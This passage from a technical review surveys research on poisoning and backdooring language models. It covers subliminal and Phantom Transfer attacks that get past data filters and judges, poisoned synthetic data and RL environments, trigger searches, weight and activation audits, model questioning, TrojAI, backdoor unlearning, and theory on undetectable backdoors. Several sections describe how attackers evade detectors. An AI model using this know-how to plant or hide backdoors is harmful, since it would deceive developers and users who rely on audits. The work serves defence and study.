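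Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Researchers usually produce it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank r sets how complex it can be. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the preference for cats was strongest at a rank of 8 and the preference for eagles at 64. Both faded at higher ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. One student chose wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it chose them in 50.4% of answers with the same instructions as in training and in 12.9% with no instructions.

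These results make subliminal learning an unreliable tool for an attacker who doesn't control the training method. The same may not be true of commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

### Phantom Transfer and informed judges

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to realistic training data and used it to test defences. In their attack, a teacher model that favours a particular person, country or religion writes short answers to everyday requests, and the attacker keeps only the answers that show no sign of the preference.

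The researchers started from 52,000 requests in a public fine-tuning set and trained four student models from three families. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. They asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on poisoned answers often named it, even when the teacher came from another family, while those trained on clean answers almost never did. This attack therefore does not need the teacher and student to share a starting point, as subliminal learning seemed to.

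The researchers then applied eleven data-level defences. One was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The others included counts of unusual words, spectral signatures, activation clustering, paraphrasing of every answer, and language-model judges. One judge received a full account of the attack, including the target, the method and the teacher. Another defence was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples, which no real defender would have.

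The informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and no other judge or word-count filter flagged more. The filters flagged clean data at about the same rate. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the students, still named the target after training on the data each defence left in.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Spectral signatures | Classifier trained on the poison |
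|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 72% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 78% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 65% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% | 36% |

Spectral signatures had no effect. The classifier completely stopped one of the four attacks, so "survives" is slightly too strong overall. Paraphrasing cut the average success rate from 60% to 33% in this model and from 57% to 39% in the full-size GPT-4.1. That is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe, but far from enough to rely on.

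The judge failed on poisoned answers that the researchers had already screened three times with the same model, again with an explanation of the attack, so most of what it could recognise was gone before any defence was applied. A real attacker could do the same with any publicly available judge, but a developer's private or stronger judge might do better. Judges in the same study were good at catching other attacks. They removed every example of an obvious backdoor, and an informed judge removed every example from two older attacks that hid information in harmless-looking answers, without discarding any clean ones.

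Two conditions limit the threat. The data sets were entirely poisoned unless the researchers stated otherwise, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poisoned. Diluting a suspicious set with other data should therefore help, although Souly and colleagues found the opposite pattern for simple backdoors. Only a supplier could realistically reach such shares, not an outsider on the web.

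However, in a version with a trigger, the backdoor still worked after the informed judge had screened the data and after paraphrasing, even though 25,000 of the 50,000 examples were clean. When the researchers tried 30 public figures as targets, more of the attacks took hold in a model with 27 billion parameters than in those with 12 or 4 billion. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should inspect the finished model in addition to any screening of its data.

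### When models write the training data

Developers such as Olmo 3's already rely on text generated by other models, and a shortage of human text gives them reason to use more. If the model that generates the text is poisoned, models trained on that text might be poisoned too.

Liang and colleagues found that a poisoned model rarely passes the poison into its answers by accident. They poisoned 2% of the training data for a model with 8 billion parameters, had it answer ordinary requests, and looked for the poison in the answers. In nearly all their tests with existing attacks, fewer than 0.5% of the answers contained it, even where the attack worked almost every time on the poisoned model itself. A backdoor or a slanted opinion shows up only when a request touches on it, and at most 0.24% of requests in the public collections they examined did. Raising the poison rate doesn't change that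 share, because the attacker doesn't control which requests the developer uses.

They then changed the attack so that the poisoned model would insert the attacker's message into answers on unrelated subjects. In many tests the message appeared in more than half of the answers, and in up to 88%. Poison could therefore grow from 2% of the first model's training data to most of the second's. But anyone who read a few dozen of the answers would see the same message where it didn't belong, and a count of repeated phrases should find it automatically, so the danger is greatest where nobody reads a sample.

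Whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student also depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained on. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares students trained only on the teacher's text with students also trained on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. A backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests passed weakly or not at all through text, but substantially through the probabilities. A developer who copies a model of uncertain origin therefore takes less risk by training only on its written answers, at least with this type of backdoor.

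Having a trusted model rewrite suspect data removes only some triggers. Wu and colleagues had three commercial models rephrase poisoned exam questions. The rephrasing removed rare words used as triggers every time, and invisible characters in at least 99.2% of cases. A trigger based on the question's subject survived in at least 99.6% of cases, and one based on the layout of the answer options always survived. This agrees with what Graf and colleagues found when they had web pages rewritten.

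### Purchased data sets and training environments

Developers often choose a data set because it raises their model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by offering data that raises the score but also plants a backdoor. They used two open models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, three tasks, and five scenarios that differed in whether the attacker supplied the training data, the benchmark or both. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples.

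All 30 combinations improved the score and planted a backdoor that worked in at least 82% of tests. In the most ordinary scenario, where the attacker sold only training data and the benchmark was genuine, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points and the backdoor worked in at least 92% of tests. Removing training examples that closely resemble test questions, the usual precaution against leaked questions, did not help. The attack was much weaker in preference training, where it succeeded at most 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once and didn't test whether any developer would adopt such data.

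A supplier also avoids the obstacles of a web crawl, and a few hundred poisoned examples can easily make up several per cent of a specialist data set. A rise in the benchmark score shows the developer that the data is useful, but not whether it is clean.

Developers also buy tasks for reinforcement learning. These come in environments, which are programs that set a problem, give the model tools and score the result. *Backdoors in RLVR* describes an attack in which a small number of poisoned tasks reward harmful answers and penalise refusals whenever a trigger is present, so training strengthens the backdoor. Perplexity filters and judges that read the tasks as text could miss this, because the harm may lie in the scoring. A developer would need to review the scoring code and check which answers it rewards.

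Even reinforcement learning in clean environments can strengthen a backdoor the model already has. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) starts with a model fine-tuned on poisoned data to send users' questions to the attacker's server. If the environments allow internet access, the model can contact this server during training, and the attacker can send back replies crafted to influence what it learns. The attacker never touches the tasks, the scoring or the training program, so inspecting them would reveal nothing wrong. The backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' programming agents barely changed during reinforcement learning, but nothing comparable encouraged those agents to use it while training.

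According to the paper, environments routinely permit outside connections and developers hardly monitor what models do in them. Blocking those connections, or allowing only those to a short list of addresses, would close this route, and the effort required would not depend on the size of the model or its corpus.

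## Tests of inspecting trained models for backdoors

A developer can audit a model before release to try to catch poison that filters missed and post-training left in place. The auditor doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what would trigger it. Researchers have tried searching for the trigger, examining the model's parameters and internal activity, and questioning the model. Others skip the search and retrain the model to erase any backdoor it may have.

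### Searching for the trigger

*ToxScreen* fine-tuned about 800 models, in six sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test searches for backdoors. Each backdoor was meant to make a model obey harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a very negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. The triggers included a single word, a longer phrase, a group of related names, a style of slang and the mention of a person. Most of the training sets were 10% poison. The auditor has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no hint about the trigger.

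In the simplest of the four methods they tested, the researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The other three methods build a string step by step using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One starts with five tokens and keeps replacing them to make a compliant answer more likely. Another is designed to weaken the internal signal that accompanies refusals.

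Ranking put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. The gradient searches never found the trigger, but instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

The ranking test was easier than a real audit because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but in a real audit, the auditor would first have to include it among the candidates.

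False alarms were also common in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the median non-trigger candidate produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking did not help identify it. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The researchers point out that a model so easy to manipulate is itself suspicious, and a developer would have reason not to release it.

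They also found a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the input influences the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour in question, a quantity they call σ₁, and compared its value with and without each candidate:

ratio = σ₁(prompt with candidate) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Planted triggers tended to bypass the refusal mechanism, which lowered the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false alarms and almost no triggers. However, the limit in the paper's methods is 0.70, so the result needs to be confirmed on new models with a limit fixed in advance.

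### How the search grows with the trigger

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible triggers of length L. The table compares the computation needed to test them with that needed to pretrain the same model on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. It assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 150 prompts per candidate trigger and 100 tokens per test.

| Trigger length | Candidates | Computation compared with pretraining |
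|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.004% |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | About 2 times as much |
| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | About 100,000 times as much |

A larger model increases the compute needed for testing and training in roughly the same proportion, so model size has little effect on testing's share of the compute budget. Checking every individual token takes a smaller share of that budget as corpora grow, but checking every three-token phrase is infeasible at any model size.

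An auditor may not need the exact trigger to find a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also set off the backdoors it examined. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on phrases for one American politician responded to the names of two others up to 97% of the time. Such substitutes make the search easier, but triggers that depend on a style or a situation may have no short substitute.

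Gradient searches are meant to find triggers without trying every possibility, but they also did poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest in recovering triggers. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), they reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger, and random sentences did about as well.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced Microsoft's scanner for models with public parameters. The scanner narrows the search by having the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce memorised pieces of poisoned examples. It then tests which strings capture an unusual share of the model's attention. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

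The memory step may not work for triggers without fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a series of novels. Only one of 512 texts generated by the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Rare poison in pretraining data could be harder still to find this way. If a model generated text in the same proportions as its training data, 250 poisoned documents would account for about one sample in 620,000 for a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and one in 14 million for a corpus of 5.9 trillion. Models may reproduce striking passages more often than that, but an auditor could still need more samples as the corpus grows, while the attacker needs the same number of documents.

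### Reading parameters and internal activity

An auditor can also look for traces of a backdoor in a suspect model's parameters without running the model. Khilar subtracts the parameters of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning of a given base model amplifies some of the same tokens, so Khilar compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most.

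In two small models, one with 360 million parameters, this token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. With an adjustment for differences in training, the method flagged none of six clean models. But an attacker who added Khilar's measure to the training objective as a penalty escaped detection in all eight trials, and the backdoor still worked every time. This attack requires control of the training, which someone who only posts text on the web does not have.

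The need for a trusted base model limits the method more. A company that fine-tunes a model it trusts has one, but a developer whose pretraining corpus contained poison does not, because the base model is poisoned too.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of what fine-tuning had changed. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. Each backdoored update replaced one web host with another under a hidden rule. When the instructions described the replacement as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47. An insider who can write a plausible explanation for a change could therefore defeat this check.

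A model's internal activity clearly shows when a known trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler components. Some components separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, though they did not necessarily control the language switch. The researchers needed triggered prompts to identify these components. This kind of work can help a developer understand a backdoor or watch for it in use, but an auditor would still need to find the trigger.

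### Questioning the model

A model can be questioned without access to its parameters. Draganov and colleagues had poisoned models with innocent-looking answers that data filters failed to catch, and they then questioned those models in three ways. The first method used Petri, a system in which one language model interrogates another and a third judges the conversation. The second method had the poisoned model continue sentences about its loyalties and favourite things, and the third asked about them directly. In the last two methods, a judge model decided whether "something is off".

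Petri barely distinguished poisoned from clean models. With its standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Sentence completion gave mixed results. Direct questions worked best, as the share of evaluations that the judge found suspicious shows:

| Planted preference | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 | Unpoisoned Gemma-3 |
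|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Tied to a trigger | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 10% |

Tying the preference to a trigger hid it well in three of the four models. Gemma-3, the only one with a clean model of the same family for comparison, still looked suspicious in 80% of evaluations. But the judge never identified a backdoor from the direct questions, and even when the preference was always active, it recognised a slant in at most 60% of evaluations. An auditor might learn that a model deserves a closer look but not what is wrong with it. The questions asked about favourites and loyalties, which suited this attack but would probably reveal nothing about a backdoor that inserts flaws into code.

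*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests another approach, which feeds each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. Across six models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. On clean models, 2 of 1,185 rounds raised a false alarm.

The detection results so far are not directly comparable, because each method faced different backdoors and had different information.

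| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking strings, *ToxScreen* | Trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of random strings | The behaviour to look for, and the trigger among the candidates |
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models | None | The parameters |
| Reading parameters, Khilar | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models | A trusted base and clean fine-tuned models |
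| Summary of changes, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 clean updates | A summary of what fine-tuning changed |

### A government programme and the effect of model size

The longest programme of tests is TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2020. Several teams built detectors for backdoors in image classifiers, game-playing agents and, later, language models. The organisers ran the detectors on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

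The teams settled on analysing parameters and reconstructing triggers. Parameter analysis was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex models. Reconstructing triggers took more computation but was arguably more successful as models grew. Khilar cites a similar decline in another parameter-based detector, whose chance of rating a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion (guessing would give 50%).

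Some inspection methods are no harder to use on larger models. In *ToxScreen*, a trigger in a 70-billion-parameter safety classifier still stood out from the other strings. A strong backdoor produces a large effect for an auditor to find, whatever the model's size.

Detectors that find reliable backdoors can do much worse on weak ones. The main language-model round of TrojAI included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors identified all of the models correctly. Reese and colleagues then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case it was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, performance declined only slightly on weak backdoors. But the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues that worked about once in 1,400 attempts was far weaker than the backdoors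 these detectors were built to find.

Clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that can look like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans and report that they often caused false alarms. An attacker could still exploit such a shortcut, so a developer may want to fix it even though nobody planted it.

### Retraining to erase unknown triggers

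Retraining avoids the search. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a known backdoor would also remove unknown ones. The study used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors that changed the output's language, mood or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation.

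In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched to German also disabled the one that switched to French, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect. Removing one of two backdoors that another group had planted while pretraining its own models also removed the other. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, almost always survived the removal of other kinds.

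Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, so that an attacker's backdoors disappear too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the same idea. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the main doubt is whether the models learned only to ignore such strings, which would not help against a trigger made of ordinary text.

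In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of triggers, including typing errors, repeated words and phrases. They trained backdoored models on unrelated science questions, then made them unlearn this material while continuing to train them on ordinary questions. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 1%. The best of seven competing methods left it between 13% and 25%, depending on the model. The treated models became slightly worse at predicting simple stories.

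These backdoors came from fine-tuning, and Rachapudi and colleagues did not test an attacker who had prepared for the method. Their companion test for whether a model needs retraining requires a clean model for comparison. A developer could skip that test and retrain every model, since retraining does not require the trigger and the computation required does not depend on the trigger's length. However, nobody can measure whether retraining has removed an unknown backdoor. Reese and colleagues similarly concluded that the removal methods in TrojAI reduced the threat but could not guarantee a clean model.

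### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor by an amount that depends on three numbers:

chance after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance, before the audit, that a model has a backdoor, d is the share of backdoors the audit finds, and f is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the audit finds 80% of them without false alarms. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the audit misses 20. It also passes the 9,900 clean models, so 20 of the 9,920 that pass have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.2%.

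Both inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of released models have backdoors or has measured what share of backdoors of unknown design an audit would find. If the audit found only 20% of them, a clean result would lower the chance that the model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.8%.

False alarms hardly change the strength of the evidence from a clean result, but they can make a positive result much weaker evidence of a backdoor. If the audit in the example also flagged 5% of clean models, about six in seven of the flagged models would be clean. The developer would need a second method to confirm an alarm before discarding a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

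Published detection rates apply to backdoors that researchers chose, usually strong ones planted by fine-tuning. A real attacker can try several designs on a small model, run the published audits and use a design that passes. Against that attacker, the detection rate could be close to zero even if the audit finds most of the backdoors in a benchmark. Repeating the audit would not help much, since it would probably miss the same designs.

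If an audit finds no backdoor, the developer can therefore report only that result, the kinds of backdoor the audit looked for, and how often it detected them in models of similar size. Stronger claims would require blind trials in which a separate team plants backdoors of its own design. TrojAI ran such trials, but they mostly did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

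## Theory of what poisoning costs and whether it can be hidden

Tests of today's audits can't show whether a better audit would find the backdoors that today's miss. A mathematical proof can cover every attack or defence of a given kind, but only under assumptions that real training may not meet. Some existing proofs are about how much poisoned data an attacker needs, and others are about whether a defender can find what the attacker planted.

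### The limit on malicious errors

The classical result on deliberately corrupted data comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. They studied a learner that sorts inputs into two classes and receives labelled examples one at a time. With probability η, an adversary replaces the next example with any input and any label. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if

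η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

To guarantee an error below 1%, for example, a learner needs the corrupted share to stay below about 0.99%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves this with only two inputs. Suppose a common input makes up 1 − ε of cases and a rare one makes up ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. At every opportunity, the adversary presents the rare input with the wrong label. The learner then sees the rare input with the right label at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at a rate of η. When these rates are equal, the data look the same whichever rule is true, so more data doesn't help. A learner that picks the wrong rule mislabels every rare input, so its error is ε.

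Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. If each label flips by chance with probability η, a rule disagrees with the data at a rate of η + (1 − 2η) × its true error. The most accurate rule still disagrees least, so a learner can find it at any flip rate below one half, given enough data. By the formula in Diochnos, a learner needs about 25 times as many examples at a flip rate of 40% as at a rate near zero. More data can make up for random mistakes, but not for malicious ones if their share of the data stays the same.

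A learner can halve the unavoidable error by answering at random when the evidence is balanced, because it is then wrong on the rare input only half the time. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to this optimum, ½ × η/(1 − η), with a realistic amount of data. If the adversary can look through the finished data set and choose which examples to corrupt, the best achievable error rises to 1.5η, or to 2η for a learner that always gives the same answer to the same input.

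### Why the limit does not rule out backdoors

These limits are reassuring to a developer who cares only about average error. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their largest corpus. If each token counts as an example, the unavoidable error at that rate is also about 0.00016%, or one wrong answer in 620,000.

But an average error rate can hide a backdoor. Kearns and Li measure error on the same mix of inputs that the training examples come from, and they remark that a learner may ignore very rare inputs because these add a negligible amount of error. An attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary users almost never type, so a model could do what the attacker wants on every triggered input and still have an average error of practically zero.

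The two-input proof also suggests why the total amount of clean data may not matter. To confuse the learner, the attacker needs only as many wrong examples of the rare input as there are correct ones. If a phrase occurs in 200 clean documents, 200 poisoned documents can balance them, whether the rest of the corpus holds a million documents or a billion. If the phrase never occurs in clean text, nothing in the data contradicts the poison. The number of poisoned examples the attacker then needs depends on how readily the model learns from them, which the proof doesn't cover.

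### How strong a trigger has to be

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, by Seddik and Seddik, studies this question in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them by a distance α in a fixed direction, and labels them as the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. A stronger trigger is easier for the model to learn but easier for people to notice.

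The classifier computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

and assigns a class according to the sign of f. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second contains a feature, u·x, which measures how far a point lies in the direction u. Seddik and Seddik compare a learner that cannot adapt its features to the data, for which the second term disappears, with one whose feature has turned towards the trigger.

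With fixed features, the poisoned points tilt the weights w by an amount proportional to πα, which is their number times their displacement. A triggered input lies a distance α along the same direction, so its output changes by an amount proportional to πα × α = πα². For the attack to keep working as π falls, πα² has to stay constant, which means that

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

With a learned feature, the squared term is about α² for a poisoned point, and training gives it a weight β proportional to πα². The output of a triggered input then changes by an amount proportional to πα² × α² = πα⁴, so that

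α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker can poison only one ten-thousandth of the previous share of the data, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger to compensate in a model with fixed features, but only 10 times stronger in a model that learns its features. Modern neural networks learn their features, so an estimate based on older, simpler models with fixed features would overstate the attacker's difficulty, and by more as the poison gets rarer.

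The attack also leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged in both cases, because the loss is proportional to π² or smaller.

### What the trigger-strength law leaves out

Seddik and Seddik offer their law as a mechanism for the observation that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the corpus, but it explains only part of that observation. If the poison rate falls while the trigger keeps the same strength, πα⁴ falls too, and the attack eventually fails. Souly and colleagues' corpora grew about 22-fold. With a fixed number of poisoned examples, the law would require a trigger 2.2 times stronger for a model that learns features and 4.7 times stronger for one that doesn't. Yet their attack still worked without a stronger trigger. The law shows that an attacker can overcome dilution by strengthening the trigger by a much smaller factor than the corpus grows, but it doesn't explain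 why dilution had no visible effect when the trigger stayed the same.

One possible reason is that their trigger was much stronger than necessary. In this model the effect of the poison levels off once πα⁴ is large, so an attacker with a very strong trigger would notice little change as the poison rate fell. According to the formulas, a rate of 0.00016% produces half the maximum effect when the trigger is about 40 times as large as the ordinary spread of the data for a learned feature, and about 1,100 times as large for fixed features. Nobody has worked out how strong a phrase in a text is on this scale, so it is hard to say whether the explanation holds.

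The tests of the law used poison rates between 1% and 36%, far above anything an outsider could reach in a web corpus. Seddik and Seddik fitted Gaussian clouds to three collections of small images, drew 10,000 training points from each, and found the slopes the law predicts. In the version based on handwritten digits, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with a learned feature and 15% without one. They also trained a neural network twice, once so that its features changed during training and once so that they barely did. At every poison rate, the attack needed a weaker trigger when the features changed.

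The model has one neuron, and the calculation assumes unlimited data and a feature that points exactly at the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature as well, its alignment with the trigger reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum. When poison is rare, even poor alignment may make the attack easier than it is with fixed features. By their formula, about 4% of the maximum would be enough at a poisoning rate of 0.00016%. The model has no hidden layers, no text and no post-training, so its exponents can't predict how many documents an attack on a language model needs.

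A stronger trigger in the training data doesn't always help the attacker. Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger in training and in the attack. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the strength of the training trigger while keeping the attack trigger fixed, as it would be if a sticker on a road sign could be only so large. In linear models, attack success rose to a peak and then declined as the training trigger got stronger, because the model classifies strongly marked examples so easily that they have little further influence on it. The same pattern appeared in a standard image network with 5% of its training data poisoned.

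Flynn and colleagues also found that the most damaging trigger lies in a direction in which clean data vary least, because the clean data do little to counteract it. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their commentary states the opposite. The finding fits the use of rare strings as triggers in text, since clean documents do almost nothing to train a model's response to such strings.

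### Damage to overall quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on between about 9 and 40 billion tokens of web text. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, number of tokens and schedule. The poison was either gibberish or French text following a trigger, but they did not measure whether the trigger worked. They measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text:

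Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

Over the poison rates tested, the damage Δ roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is now the poison rate. The exponent a was generally not a whole number.

There is a simple reason to expect an exponent of 2. Training on clean data brings the parameters to a minimum of the loss, and a small amount of poison moves that minimum by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is almost flat near its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and therefore with ε². Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss is smooth and the clean solution is a proper minimum, so a fractional exponent means that at least one of these conditions fails.

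They suggest that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples carry much of the information. Suppose that the chance of an example larger than t falls as t^(−q), and that the learner limits the influence of any example to a cap τ. A low cap discards useful information from rare clean examples, and a high one gives poison more influence. If clean data are plentiful, the error is roughly

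(τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)²

where the first term is the lost information and the second is the influence of the poison. The two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q). Substituting this value gives an error proportional to ε^(2 − 2/q), which has a fractional exponent for most values of q.

The result changes if clean data are not plentiful. When the number of parameters and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio, each parameter in this model depends on only a few examples. Most parameters are then unaffected by poisoned examples, but the rest have too little clean data to outweigh the poison. The error becomes roughly τ^(−q) + ετ², which the best cap τ reduces to about ε^(q/(q + 2)). With q = 2, reducing the poison rate tenfold reduces the damage tenfold if data are plentiful, but only about threefold if they are not. The exponent depends on whether the poison rate or the ratio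 of parameters to examples goes to zero first.

This matters for scaling because developers usually enlarge models and corpora together, as in the second case. But Halder and colleagues place their language-model experiments in the first case because they argue that far fewer parameters are effectively in use. They also warn that the measured law may not hold at very small poison rates. Their theory has to assume that stopping training after a finite time acts like the cap τ, since a model learns some things quickly and others very slowly. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model supported the heavy tail this assumption requires, but the link to real training remains a hypothesis.

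Sensitivity to poison changed with both model size and training time. At the end of the planned training, larger models had a larger C and a larger exponent a. A larger C means more damage at high poison rates, while a larger a means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. If the fitted laws held at all rates, a larger model would be damaged more than a smaller one above some poison rate and less below it. During training, the exponent began near 1, then rose in the larger models and fell in the smaller ones, so measuring it in one model at one time does not reliably predict its value in another model or at another time.

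A growing corpus still hinders an attacker who only wants to lower model quality, because the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. A backdoor needs such a small share that any of these exponents implies a loss of quality too small to notice.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography gives the most pessimistic results on whether a defender could find a backdoor by other means. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed two ways that someone paid to train a classifier could hide a backdoor that the customer cannot detect, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

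The first works for any model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model, so that inputs containing a valid signature get the answer the trainer wants and all others get the normal answer. A customer who can only send queries cannot find the difference without forging a signature, but one who can read the parameters might notice the check.

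The second construction deceives even that customer. It applies to certain models with randomly chosen features, where training only determines how to combine them. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but secretly manipulates the random numbers. The model looks genuine to someone who has its design, its parameters and all of its training data.

These results mean that no audit can find every backdoor in a model from an untrusted source. They don't apply directly to someone who posts text on the web, because that person controls neither the parameters nor the random numbers. A developer can prevent both attacks by training its own model and generating its own random numbers, but one who builds on a downloaded model is still exposed to the first. The second construction has been proved only for simple learners, but Draguns and colleagues later built cryptographic checks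 into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues used a game to study when defence against backdoors is possible, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses a function and a backdoored version of it, which must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender receives one of the two and has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, whose code reveals nothing useful about how they work.

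The attacker in this game chooses the backdoored function directly. Someone who poisons data depends on training to produce the intended function, and the training procedure may be unable to learn an obfuscated function.

### Rules that an attacker plants through labels

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalizes this difference as a theorem. Let V be the attacker's rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through the examples' labels. The attacker may choose what kind of inputs to use, but the mix of inputs must be the same in training and testing.

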